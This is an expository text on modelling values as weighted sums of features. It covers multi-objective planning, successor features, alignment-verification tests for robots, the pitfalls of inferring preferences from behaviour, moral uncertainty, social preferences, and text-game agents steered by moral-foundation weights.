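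The set is usually smaller than the Pareto front, because it leaves out unsupported options as well as dominated ones. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) gives the example of solutions that trade accuracy against interpretability, of which the set keeps only those that are best under some weighting of the two. The set also needs only one policy from any group that ties. A person whose weight is exactly 0.24 is indifferent between frankness, tact and every lottery between them, so infinitely many policies are best at that weight, but a planner who has frankness and tact can ignore the lotteries.

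*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) recommends the convex coverage set as a starting point for compromise in a group, because it contains a best policy for each member's own weights. However, it may not contain the best compromise. Suppose Ana and Ben must agree on one reply this month, choosing between frankness, praise and the clumsy hedge. Frankness is worth 7 to one of them and 3 to the other, praise is worth the reverse, and the hedge is worth 4 to both. If they want the less satisfied person to be as satisfied as possible, they should choose the hedge, but the set leaves it out because it is unsupported.

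Solving the problem for every possible weight vector would be impractical. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) extends a procedure that computes the set by solving it for only a few. The procedure starts with the extreme weights, where one feature has all the weight, and finds the best policy for each. It then finds the thresholds at which the best of the known policies changes, and solves the problem again at those weights. If this produces a better policy, the procedure adds it to the set and calculates new thresholds. If no threshold yields an improvement, the set is complete.

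In the one-month example, the extreme weights give frankness (h = 1) and praise (h = 0). At the threshold between them, 0.5, each is worth 5 and tact is worth 6, so tact joins the set. The new thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6. No policy is worth more than 6 at either, so the search ends after solving the problem for five weightings. Checking only the thresholds is enough because the values of the best known policy and of any undiscovered policy both follow straight lines between neighbouring thresholds. One straight line's lead over another is largest at one end, so an undiscovered policy that beats the best known one anywhere between two thresholds also beats it at one of them.

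### Successor features

A planner may also want to know how each policy would do from any point along the way. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) represents this with each policy's *successor features*, written ψ(s, a), which are the feature expectations of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent can learn them step by step, because the successor features of an action equal the features it produces now plus γ times the successor features expected at the next step. The calculation (10, 0) + 0.9 × (10, 10) = (19, 9) is an example of this rule.

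The value of the action is then w·ψ(s, a). When the weights change, the agent can re-evaluate a stored policy with one weighted sum, without new experience or planning. If Ben's honesty weight fell to 0.2, frankness would be worth 3.8 + 7.2 = 11 to him and tact 11.4, so he would switch to tact. Barreto and colleagues compare such changes to an animal wanting water more when thirsty and food more when hungry, and to changing prices at a firm with a stable production line. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) still evaluates policies this way.

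Successor features, ψ, extend the separation between facts and values to consequences over time. But they describe what will happen if the agent follows a particular policy, and an agent usually learns a policy because it was good under some earlier weights. The agent can calculate exactly how well each old policy would do under the current weights, but it may find that none of them does well.

Barreto and colleagues combine the stored policies using a method they call generalized policy improvement. In each state, the agent considers every available action paired with every stored policy it could follow afterward, and takes the action from the pair with the highest weighted sum. It repeats the comparison in the next state, where a different stored policy may give the highest sum. Suppose an agent has stored only a policy of frankness and a policy of praise, but has learned the successor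 features of all three replies. In the one-month case, it will choose tact for Cleo, which neither stored policy would ever choose. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored one.

The policy an agent builds from its stored policies may still fall short of the best possible one, but Alegre and colleagues prove that it can't if the stored policies form a convex coverage set. If the set is incomplete, they prove that the shortfall is at most proportional to the greatest distance between any weights that might come up and the nearest weights for which the agent has learned a best policy. The shortfall is therefore small if the agent has trained on weights similar to those it is likely to meet.

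In their experiments, the program needed surprisingly few policies. In one task, a submarine trades treasure against time on a grid of 10 by 11 cells. After learning three policies, the program could reproduce the entire coverage set by combining them. In another task, a simulated robot arm reaches towards four targets whose importance varies. The program solved this after learning five policies, while the rival methods still fell short after three times as many additional rounds. Both are small simulated tasks with known features, so they don't show how many policies a person or a household robot would need.

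### When two weight vectors count as the same values

Ana and Ben behave identically in the two-month example and differently in the one-month example, so whether their weights count as the same values depends on which situations we compare them in. The strictest standard requires agreement in every conceivable situation. Only weights in the same proportions meet it, because if the proportions differ, we can invent a pair of options that the two people would rank in opposite orders. For example, someone with an honesty weight of 0.65 is as frank as Ana about the manuscript, but Ana would give up two points of comfort for one more point of honesty and that person would not.

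Brown and colleagues' standard for robots is looser because it concerns one environment at a time. In that environment, every policy that is best under the robot's weights must also be best under the human's. In the two-month example, any robot with positive weights and more than 24% of the total on honesty meets this standard for Ana.

This relation isn't always symmetric. Suppose a human has an honesty weight of exactly 0.24 and is indifferent between frankness and tact. A robot with Ana's weights shares this human's values, because it will be frank and the human doesn't mind. But a robot with the human's weights doesn't share Ana's values, because it might be tactful when Ana prefers frankness. A robot with zero weight on everything doesn't share the values of anyone with a real preference, because any behaviour fits its weights.

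Brown and colleagues used the standard to design a test for robots. In each state, the tester pairs every action that is best for the human with every action that isn't, and subtracts the second action's successor features from the first's. The robot passes if its weights give every difference a positive weighted sum. Most of the differences are usually redundant. For Ana and a robot with positive weights, it is enough to check whether the robot prefers (19, 9) to (11.4, 11.4).

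The tester can ask the robot which of two sequences of events it prefers instead of asking it to state its weights. In one small grid world, the human's reward function gave 50 for reaching a goal, −1 for each ordinary cell and −50 for each water cell. Two comparisons were enough to verify any rational robot that used the same features as the human. The robot had to prefer reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary cells, and prefer ordinary cells to water.

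Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions is enough for a tester who can only watch the robot to verify it with certainty, because a robot that acts at random might give the right answer every time. In grid worlds with randomly generated misaligned robots, questions about weights or preferences gave perfect accuracy, as the theory requires, while tests based on actions sometimes passed robots they should have failed.

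The later experiments, published in 2021, used a simulated driving task in which the human's weights were also unknown, so the test generator had to learn them from the human's answers to comparisons. When a program played the human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of these used only six of the 100 questions the program had answered. In a pilot with real human preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%. The researchers supplied those preferences themselves and judged a robot truly aligned if one sample of its driving looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", because a robot may drive well on an ordinary route and badly in situations it rarely reaches. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about how the test would work for the public.

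A robot that passes a test in one environment may fail in another, as Ben would if Ana tested him on the two-month case and then sent him to a friend she would never see again. Brown and colleagues give a theoretical answer by imagining a tester who can build any environment. In each state, the robot can stay or take a gamble that leads to either the state the human likes best or the one the human likes least. In one environment the odds are slightly too poor for the human to accept, so the robot should stay, and in a second they are slightly better than the human requires, so it should gamble. A robot that chooses correctly in every state of both environments must value each state almost as the human does, when both sets of values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It will then do nearly as well as possible under the human's reward function in any environment with the same states.

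The method can distinguish between people who give the same answer to the friend. On Ana's scale, praise is worth 3, tact 6 and frankness 7. Tact is three-quarters of the way from praise to frankness, so she would give up a guaranteed tactful reply for a gamble between frankness and praise if the chance of frankness were above 75%. The person with an honesty weight of 0.65 would want a chance of at least 83%, so at 80% only Ana would gamble.

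Brown and colleagues count this as a test with two queries, but for each query the robot must give its whole policy, with an action for every state. The proof also assumes a perfectly rational robot and a tester who can write down the human's reward function.

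## What a weight means and what it does not

Ana's weights are 0.7 for honesty and 0.3 for comfort. If a reply gains one point of honesty and loses about 2.3 points of comfort (0.7/0.3), its total stays the same, so she is indifferent to the change. The ratio of two weights is therefore an exchange rate, the amount of one feature that an agent would give up for one more unit of another. Ben would give up only 0.43 points of comfort for a point of honesty, and Cleo would give up exactly one. Decision analysts call this a *value trade-off*. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines it as how much an agent must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another.

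A single weight doesn't measure how much of one feature a person would give up for another. Suppose Ana gives honesty a weight of 0.7 and comfort 0.3, then starts to give usefulness a weight of 0.2 while keeping the other two in the same ratio. Her weight on honesty falls to 0.56 because the weights have to add up to 1, but she would still give up 2.3 points of comfort for a point of honesty. Anyone who compares weights from two studies with different lists of features can mistake a fall like this for a change of values.

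The exchange rate is also constant. Ana would give up 2.3 points of comfort for a point of honesty whether the friend is cheerful or close to tears. If that seems wrong, we can rescale the features. Suppose a raw score x counts as √(10x), as in the earlier example of the clumsy hedge. For small changes, Cleo would then give up about three raw points of comfort for one of honesty when a reply scores 1 on honesty and 9 on comfort, but only a third of a point when those scores are reversed. Her rate varies because the square root is curved, even though her weights are still equal.

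### The scale of a feature

An exchange rate depends on its units. Suppose someone scores honesty from 0 to 100 and Ben keeps his weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

| Reply | Honesty out of 10, weights (0.3, 0.7) | Honesty out of 100, weights (0.3, 0.7) | Honesty out of 100, weights (0.03, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank criticism | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Tactful criticism | 6 | 22.2 | 6 |
| Warm praise | 7 | 7 | 7 |
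| Choice | Warm praise | Frank criticism | Warm praise |

Ben switches to frankness although neither he nor the friend has changed. Dividing his honesty weight by 10 restores all three totals. Rescaled to add up to 1, his new weights are about 0.04 for honesty and 0.96 for comfort. Ana's become 0.19 and 0.81, so she would appear to care mainly about comfort, although she is as frank as before.

Moving the zero point of a scale does not change which reply scores highest in a choice like this one. If honesty were scored from 5 to 15 instead of 0 to 10, every reply's total would rise by the same amount.

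### Importance without a range

The statement "honesty matters more than comfort" is incomplete for the same reason. It leaves out how much of each is at stake. Suppose Ana can answer another question from the friend bluntly, at (10, 2), or with a slight, kind exaggeration, at (9, 8). Her totals are 7.6 and 8.7, so she exaggerates, because the six extra points of comfort are worth 1.8 to her and the extra point of honesty is worth 0.7.

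Decision analysts often rescale each feature so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. Each weight then has to reflect the value of going from the worst option to the best on that feature. In this choice, Ana's weights would be 0.7 for honesty and 1.8 for comfort, or 0.28 and 0.72 if scaled to add up to 1. If she instead reported her general priorities as 0.7 and 0.3, the blunt reply would score 0.7 and the kind one 0.3, and the analyst would recommend the blunt reply, which she likes less.

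*Swing weighting* is a way to avoid this mistake. The analyst asks the person to imagine an option at its worst on every feature and to say which feature she would most like to raise to its best level. The person then judges how much each other improvement is worth compared with that one. Here Ana would first raise comfort from 2 to 8, and she would value raising honesty from 9 to 10 about 39% as much.

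Other things being equal, a feature's weight should grow with the range of its outcomes. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments that compared swing weights, trade-off weights and direct ratings of importance. The direct ratings did not change with the range at all. So a survey that asks people how important honesty is to them doesn't give us weights, unless the respondents and the analyst happen to have the same range in mind.

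### Different beliefs

Two people with the same weights can also act differently. Dora has Ana's weights but expects frank criticism to cause the friend serious distress, which she scores at −20 for comfort. Her total for frankness is 7 − 6 = 1, against 6 for tact and 3 for praise, so she chooses tact. Cleo also chooses tact, but she does so because her weights differ from Ana's, while her expectations are the same.

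If Dora and Cleo both learned that the friend takes criticism no worse than Ana thought, Dora would become frank, while Cleo would stay tactful. Dora's forecast doesn't have to be extreme for her to choose tact. With her weights, she chooses it once the expected comfort from frankness falls below about −3.3, so a chance of distress slightly above one in six would be enough.

An observer who sees only a person's choices has more unknowns than observed quantities, as Rawat and Rust (2026) show for decisions over time in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a person chooses between two actions in each of ten states. Ten probabilities, one per state, describe her behaviour, but Rawat and Rust count 211 numbers in the discount factor, rewards and beliefs that might explain it.

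Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The observer can then estimate the probabilities from data and attribute everything else to preferences. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and Dora's case shows why. If the friend would in fact have taken frankness at (10, 0), the observer would use that score for Dora too and conclude, as with Cleo, that her honesty weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

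The opposite assumption works where there is little doubt about what people want. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants only to win the game. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, they could then infer from the directions of the serves how the players thought each direction would affect their chances. Nobody can make that assumption about replies to a friend, because the aims are what is in dispute.

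False beliefs can also be hard to detect when they come from a bias in how people read results. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. If she mistakes a fifth of her failures for successes, an option that works half the time seems to her to work 60% of the time. They prove that she behaves exactly like an unbiased person in a world where the true rates are the ones she perceives, so an observer who sees only her actions can do no better than guess whether she is biased.

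An observer who can intervene has a better chance of detecting confirmation bias, where people discount bad results more heavily the more confident they are. If the observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will abandon it and a biased one will carry on. The proof by Biechy and colleagues requires that the person starts out very confident and that the observer controls the results. The same test can fail for someone who misreads results at a fixed rate.

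### Features that an agent leaves out

Suppose Ana has never considered whether her reply will help the friend improve the draft overnight. Her colleague Eva has considered it and thinks it doesn't matter, but otherwise shares Ana's values. The model gives them identical totals, because a feature with zero weight adds nothing to the sum, just like a feature that was left out.

Eva and Ana respond differently when someone points out that a discouraged friend will fix few faults by morning. Eva has nothing to reconsider, but Ana may find that she cares enough about usefulness to switch to tact. It is debatable whether her values changed or she only noticed what they already were. If she only noticed them, her earlier weights described her habits of attention as well as her values.

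Such omissions seem to be common. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite Nutt's finding that firms often use too few criteria to evaluate strategic alternatives, and that a wider set leads to better decisions. They also cite a warning that people may work on the wrong problem, with objectives they would not consider the most critical on reflection.

Observers can leave out features too. If an observer scored only honesty and comfort, they would see Ana give a tactful answer after the reminder and would estimate her honesty weight at between 0.4 and 0.6, even though she still trades honesty against comfort at her old rate.

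### Different readings of the same value

Two flatmates have ten hours of chores to divide, and one of them works long shifts. They can do five hours each, or the one with more free time can do seven. The flat will be equally clean either way, and both flatmates give fairness most of the weight. One takes fairness to mean equal hours, and scores the even division 10 and the uneven one 4. The other takes it to mean equal sacrifice, and reverses the scores. They choose differently, and no change in their positive weights would make them agree, because each of them scores the two options differently only on fairness.

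Asking each flatmate which division is fairer, leaving everything else aside, would reveal such a disagreement. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues build this question into their method for learning the values of a society. They call the meaning of a value its *grounding*, and they ask each agent which of two courses of events is better by a single value, such as fairness, and which is better overall. They learn the scores from the first kind of comparison and the weights from the second. They also calculate how well a shared grounding fits everyone, from the proportion of pairs that it ranks the same way each agent does. A shared grounding for fairness would fit the flatmates poorly, and their weights on fairness would be hard to compare because they would refer to different things.

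### Noise

Under the logit rule, larger weights have the same effect on choices as less noise. Rawat and Rust's version of the rule divides each option's value by a number σ that measures the noise, so doubling all the weights is equivalent to halving σ. Someone with weights of (1.4, 0.6) and a σ of 1 has the same chance of making each choice as someone with weights of (0.7, 0.3) and a σ of 0.5.

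The ratio of the weights is easier to recover, but doing so takes more than one kind of choice. Someone with an honesty weight of 0.61 and a σ of 1 prefers frankness to tact 52% of the time, and so does someone with Ana's weights and a σ of 12. If we offer them frankness and praise instead, the first person chooses frankness 90% of the time and the second only 58%. For the first person, frankness's lead has grown from 0.1 to 2.2, which is more than twice their σ. For the second, the lead is 4, which is only a third of their σ.

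The word "noise" may also be unfair to the person. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists assume that she makes the best choice every time and responds to things the observer can't see. Perhaps Ana is tactful on the days when the friend looks tired. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often write the same formula but treat the randomness as a preference for varied behaviour. In studies that rely on recorded judgments, annotation errors also add to σ.

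### Preferences and planning

Every test so far depends on the assumption that people try to get what they value and mostly succeed. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what an observer could conclude without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including skill, habit and bias. The observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. The observer then looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

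The trouble is that any reward function fits. For any R, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Several very different accounts of Ana therefore predict the same frank replies:

- She weighs honesty and comfort at 0.7 and 0.3 and picks the highest total.
- She values nothing and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce her behaviour.
- She values only doing, at each moment, whatever she in fact does.
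- Her weights are −0.7 and −0.3, and she always picks the lowest total.

The last account gives frankness −7, tact −6 and praise −3, so frankness is the lowest. It agrees with the first account about every choice she could face. New facts could separate Dora from Cleo only because we assumed both were aiming for a high total.

This matters for helping Ana, though not for predicting her, because a machine that acted on the last account would try to surround her with lies and misery. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function that behaviour alone cannot rule out makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

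Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest hypothesis, as scientists usually do when they have too many, doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it down. For any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, which takes very little code. A few more lines turn the policy into the account on which Ana values nothing, or the one on which she values whatever she does, so those accounts are always close to the shortest possible. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so the account with negative weights is about as simple as the sensible one.

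The remaining step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the account people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the shortest one. They argue that it has to specify human biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. Judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures and even within one person, and nobody has yet found a simple way to derive them from behaviour.

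This is the weakest part of the argument. A reasonable account may be very long and still be the shortest way to generate behaviour as complicated as a person's, just as the laws of physics may be long and still be the shortest description of everything that has happened. The odd accounts would then be longer, since constructing them would require writing out the reasonable account first. But simplicity would favour the sensible Ana over the Ana with negative weights by no more than the length of two minus signs, which is little protection if a mistake would be disastrous.

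Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A different kind of data may not remove the need for them. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a further rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

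In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to find out how few assumptions are needed to infer what people value. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. The natural explanation is that he underestimated the work. A program that assumed he was overvaluing the short term might instead infer that he enjoys writing all night, and delete his draft so that he could do it again.

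They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This does not rule out someone who consistently pursues the reverse of his values, so they added a second assumption, either that people plan nearly as well as possible or that the researcher already knows what they wanted in some of the tasks. They then trained a neural network to learn how simulated, biased agents planned their way around a grid. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

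Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that inferring reward from behaviour requires a model of how behaviour follows from reward, and that no simple model will be entirely right. They therefore study how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. Inferring weights from choices also requires such a model. Here the model is that Ana picks the option with the highest total, with or without logit noise, and we can infer her exchange rate from her choices only if this is roughly true of her.

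### Weights and credences in moral theories

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) uses a weighted sum for a different purpose, to guide an agent that isn't sure which moral theory is correct. For each action, the agent multiplies the score each theory gives it by the agent's *credence* in that theory, the probability it assigns to the theory being right, and adds up the results.

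Credences can produce the same behaviour as weights. Suppose Iris thinks there is a 70% chance that only honesty matters and a 30% chance that only comfort does. If both views use the scale from 0 to 10, her expected totals are 7 for frankness, 6 for tact and 3 for praise, the same as Ana's, so she is frank. But if Iris could find out which view is right before replying, she would choose frankness or praise accordingly and score 10 in either case. That is three points more than she expects from frankness now, so she might delay her reply to think about ethics. Ana is certain that both features matter, so she doesn't have this reason to delay.

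A weight and a credence also differ when a scale changes. Ben could correct for the new honesty scale by dividing his weight by 10. Iris can't adjust a credence this way, because the probability that a theory is true doesn't depend on the units of its scores. She therefore needs to put the theories' scores on a common scale before she can add them, and it is unclear where that scale would come from.

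Ecoffet and Lehman show the consequences with a trolley problem, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley away from X people and towards one. Under a utilitarian theory, which scores actions by the number of people harmed, diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under a deontological theory, which treats causing harm as worse than allowing it, the scores are −1 and 0. With equal credence in both theories, the weighted sum favours diverting the trolley if X is more than 2. Changing the deontological scores to −10 and 0 leaves that theory's ranking of the actions, and of any lotteries over them, unchanged, but the agent then diverts the trolley only if X is more than 11.

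One remedy is to divide each theory's scores by their typical spread across the available actions. Multiplying the deontological scores by 10 also multiplies their spread by 10, so the change cancels out. In simulations on a small grid, Ecoffet and Lehman found that this method, which they call *variance voting*, gave the same decisions on both scales.

It shares a drawback with rescaling features to the range of the available options. Adding a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people made the agent stop diverting the trolley in many cases, even though neither theory ever favoured the new action. The action widened the spread of the utilitarian scores more than that of the deontological ones, which reduced the influence of the utilitarian preference for diverting the trolley.

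Their other method gives each theory an equal budget of votes, scales the votes by credence, and lets the theories compete. The doomsday action did not affect this method, but the method rarely chose compromises. In one problem the agent could do nothing, push a large man in front of the trolley, or divert the trolley towards two people. Diverting it was a tolerable second choice for both theories. The method almost always chose the first choice of the theory with the higher credence, however narrow its majority, whereas variance voting chose the compromise when the credences were close. These qualitative results come from one training run per variant, but they illustrate a general limit. According to Arrow's theorem on voting, any deterministic method that always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let a single theory dictate the outcome.

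Both methods assume that some theories have no common scale. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a common scale may exist but be hard to find. If so, researchers could ask people to score actions under each theory directly, or ask them what an uncertain agent should do in various cases and work out the exchange rates between theories from the answers.

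## Moral dispositions written as weight vectors

A *moral disposition* is a stable tendency to resolve moral conflicts in a certain way. Ana's frankness counts as one if she is also frank with other friends and will still be frank next year. In the model, a disposition is a weight vector w, so calling someone generous, spiteful or loyal is a claim about their weights. The simplest case has two features, a person's own payoff and someone else's.

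### One's own payoff and another person's

Suppose you decide how to split some money with a stranger. Psychologists call the balance between your weight on your own payoff and your weight on the stranger's your *social value orientation*, and they express it as an angle θ:

value = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other's payoff

An altruist, at 90°, cares only about the stranger's payoff. A cooperator, at 45°, weighs the two payoffs equally and so maximizes their sum. An individualist, at 0°, cares only about their own payoff. A competitor, at −45°, wants to be as far ahead of the stranger as possible and so gives the stranger's payoff a negative weight. The competitor's weights, (1, −1), add up to 0, so they can't be rescaled to add up to 1 as Ana's do, but an angle can still describe them.

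| Split (own, other) | Altruist (0, 1) | Cooperator (1, 1) | Individualist (1, 0) | Competitor (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ($50, $100) | 100 | 150 | 50 | −50 |
| B ($80, $80) | 80 | 160 | 80 | 0 |
| C ($100, $50) | 50 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| D ($85, $10) | 10 | 95 | 85 | 75 |
| Choice | A | B | C | D |

Split D pays both people less than C, so nobody with two positive weights would choose it. The competitor chooses D, giving up $15 so that the stranger gets $40 less. As the angle rises from −45° to 90°, the choice changes from D to C at about −21°, from C to B at 34° and from B to A at 56°.

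In *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (2011), Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf estimate a person's angle from six choices, each made on a sliding scale of splits. They classify people above about 57° as altruists, those between 22° and 57° as prosocial, those between −12° and 22° as individualists, and the rest as competitors. These labels don't determine how someone will choose among other splits. For example, a person at 30° is prosocial by their cutoffs but would choose C here.

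### Weights that depend on who is ahead

Suppose Finn will give up $20 so that a stranger gains $30 when this changes their payoffs from ($100, $50) to ($80, $80), but not when it changes them from ($50, $100) to ($30, $130). The feature difference is (−20, 30) in both cases, so no fixed weights on the two payoffs can explain both choices.

In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) let the weight on the other person's payoff depend on who is ahead. The weight is ρ when the chooser is ahead and σ when behind, and the chooser's own payoff gets the remaining weight. If Finn has a ρ of 0.45 and a σ of 0, the split of ($100, $50) is worth 55 + 22.5 = 77.5 to him and the even split is worth 80, so he shares. When he is behind, only his own payoff counts, so he keeps the $20. Charness and Rabin also lower the weight on someone who has behaved badly.

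Finn's weights are constant if we choose different features. His value for a split equals his own payoff, minus ρ times the amount by which he is ahead, plus σ times the amount by which he is behind. His weights on those three features are always (1, −0.45, 0).

The signs of ρ and σ distinguish several dispositions. A competitor has negative values for both. Someone who dislikes inequality in either direction has a positive ρ and a negative σ, and will pay to reduce a richer person's payoff. Someone who wants everyone to do well, and the worse-off most of all, has positive values for both, with ρ larger than σ.

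Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, estimated weights like these for 174 students in Zurich. Each student made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. In 39 of them the partner had not acted beforehand, and in the other 78 the partner had first treated the student kindly or unkindly. The students repeated the experiment about three months later. The researchers used a statistical method to sort the students into a small number of types and estimate each type's weights from the choices, without defining the types in advance.

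The students fell into three types, none of them purely selfish. Roughly 40% were strong altruists, who would give up more than 80 cents to give their partner a dollar when ahead, but only about 20 cents when behind. About half were moderate altruists, who would give up around 15 cents when ahead and less than 10 when behind. The remaining tenth or so were mostly selfish when ahead but put a negative weight on the partner's payoff when behind. The types were stable over the three months. They also predicted the students' choices in other games, and estimating separate weights for each student improved those predictions little or not at all.

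This is good evidence that a few weight vectors can describe how students divide money in a laboratory. The features were sums of money that everyone could read off a screen, but features such as honesty and loyalty have no common unit.

### Duties, principles and moral foundations

Philosophers and psychologists have drawn up longer lists of moral considerations. Most of these lists came without weights, and some of the people who wrote them explicitly rejected fixed weights. Other researchers have turned the lists into features and estimated weights from dilemmas about self-driving cars and from physicians' decisions.

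In *The Right and the Good*, W. D. Ross (1930) lists duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs, return favours, distribute goods justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. He calls these *prima facie* duties, meaning each counts for or against an act but another may override it. Several of them concern the past, so the description of the world state must include who made a promise or did a favour.

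Ross imagines that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. He thinks one should keep the promise, though a much larger gain could justify breaking it. A weighted sum gives this answer if keeping the promise is itself worth, say, 50 units. But Ross did not believe that duties have fixed weights. He thought the duty not to harm is generally stronger than the duty to help, and that no general rule settles conflicts between duties. Quoting Aristotle, he wrote that "the decision rests with perception".

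Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out the best-known list of principles in medical ethics in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979): respect for the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. These can conflict. If an adult refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, for example, autonomy favours accepting the refusal and doing good favours the transfusion. Beauchamp and Childress want doctors to weigh the principles in each case, without weights fixed in advance, and to give reasons for overriding one, such as that no lesser infringement would achieve the aim.

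Moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, describes what people care about. Its five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some later versions add liberty. In American studies, liberals rate care and fairness well above the other three, while conservatives rate all five about equally. Adding up these concerns isn't part of the theory, and Haidt thinks most moral judgments are quick intuitions.

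The ratings come from a questionnaire in which respondents rate how relevant each concern is to right and wrong and how far they agree with certain moral statements. They aren't asked how much loyalty they would give up to prevent a given harm, so the scores rate importance without specifying a range of outcomes. Researchers who use the scores as weights add the assumption that they reflect such trade-offs.

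### Text-game agents with moral profiles

In *Patronus*, Sagar makes this assumption in an experiment at Delft University of Technology. Sagar rescales the average questionnaire scores of American liberals, moderates and conservatives so that each group's scores add up to 1.

| Weight on | Liberal | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.262 | 0.237 | 0.195 |
| Fairness | 0.273 | 0.243 | 0.198 |
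| Loyalty | 0.173 | 0.185 | 0.202 |
| Authority | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.215 |
| Sanctity | 0.118 | 0.143 | 0.190 |

The agents play text adventures from Jiminy Cricket, a collection of 25 games whose makers marked the morally good and bad actions. An agent reads a description of a scene and picks a command from a list that a language model suggests. It learns to estimate how much each command will help it progress. Sagar's agents then subtract a moral penalty from this estimate, equal to 10 times the weighted sum of the command's vices minus its virtues.

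The liberal agent therefore loses 2.62 points for an act of harm, and the conservative agent loses 1.95. For an act of subversion, the vice opposed to authority, they lose 1.74 and 2.15. If an agent could progress equally well by hurting a guard or by disobeying him, the liberal agent would disobey him and the conservative agent would hurt him. But the conservative agent's preference is slight, and it would choose an act of degradation, for which it loses 1.90 points, over an act of harm.

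Each agent trained for up to 10,000 steps from five starting points in each of five games. Harm followed the weights on care, with average totals of 0.79 for the liberal agent, 0.83 for the moderate and 0.88 for the conservative. Cheating did not follow the weights on fairness. The liberal and conservative agents both scored 0.16 and the moderate scored 0.14, which Sagar attributes partly to chance in what the agents explored. The moderate agent was also credited with far more acts of care than the liberal one, but only because the labels wrongly credited the player with care when one of the games stopped the player from entering a dangerous area.

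A language model supplied the labels, and Sagar entirely disagreed with 19% of a sample of 150. Of the 767 labels, 63.5% were for harm, but only five were for loyalty and one for sanctity, so the weights on those two foundations had almost no labels to act on. With equal weights on all five foundations, an agent completed 6.29% of the games on average, against 6.55% for an agent with no moral penalty, and committed about a third as many vices for each percentage point completed. These results overstate how well the method works, because Sagar used the same labels to steer the agents and to grade them.

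Two earlier bachelor's theses at Delft used more extreme weights and a single game, the murder mystery *Suspect*. The students scored the game's morally significant actions themselves, from −3 to 3 on each foundation. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Timmerman (2023) gave all the moral weight to one foundation at a time. The table shows the results for agents that always took the highest-scoring command.

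| Moral weight | Immorality | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 1.62% |
| Equal on all five | 0.26 | 0% |
| Care only | 1.38 | 2.77% |
| Fairness only | 0.80 | 0.52% |
| Loyalty only | 5.52 | 2.41% |
| Authority only | 0.66 | 0.19% |
| Purity (sanctity) only | 4.32 | 5.18% |

Some of the odd figures can be explained from the logs. The loyalty agent got stuck repeating the command "enter phone", sometimes 60 times, and each time the player hit their head on the telephone. Self-harm counted against care, but care had no weight for this agent, so nothing discouraged the behavior. The care agent kept dancing with another character because each dance scored a point for care. The low scores of the fairness and authority agents overlap because the students marked every theft as both cheating and subversion, so a weight on either one discouraged stealing.

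Timmerman ran each setting only once. The results changed when the agents used the logit rule instead of always taking the best command, with the agent with no moral weight committing the fewest immoral acts per percentage point completed. An agent with half its moral weight on care and half on purity scored close to the average of the care and purity agents, and Timmerman suggests that such results may carry over to other mixtures. The model gives no reason to expect this, since behaviour can switch abruptly at a threshold between two weight vectors.

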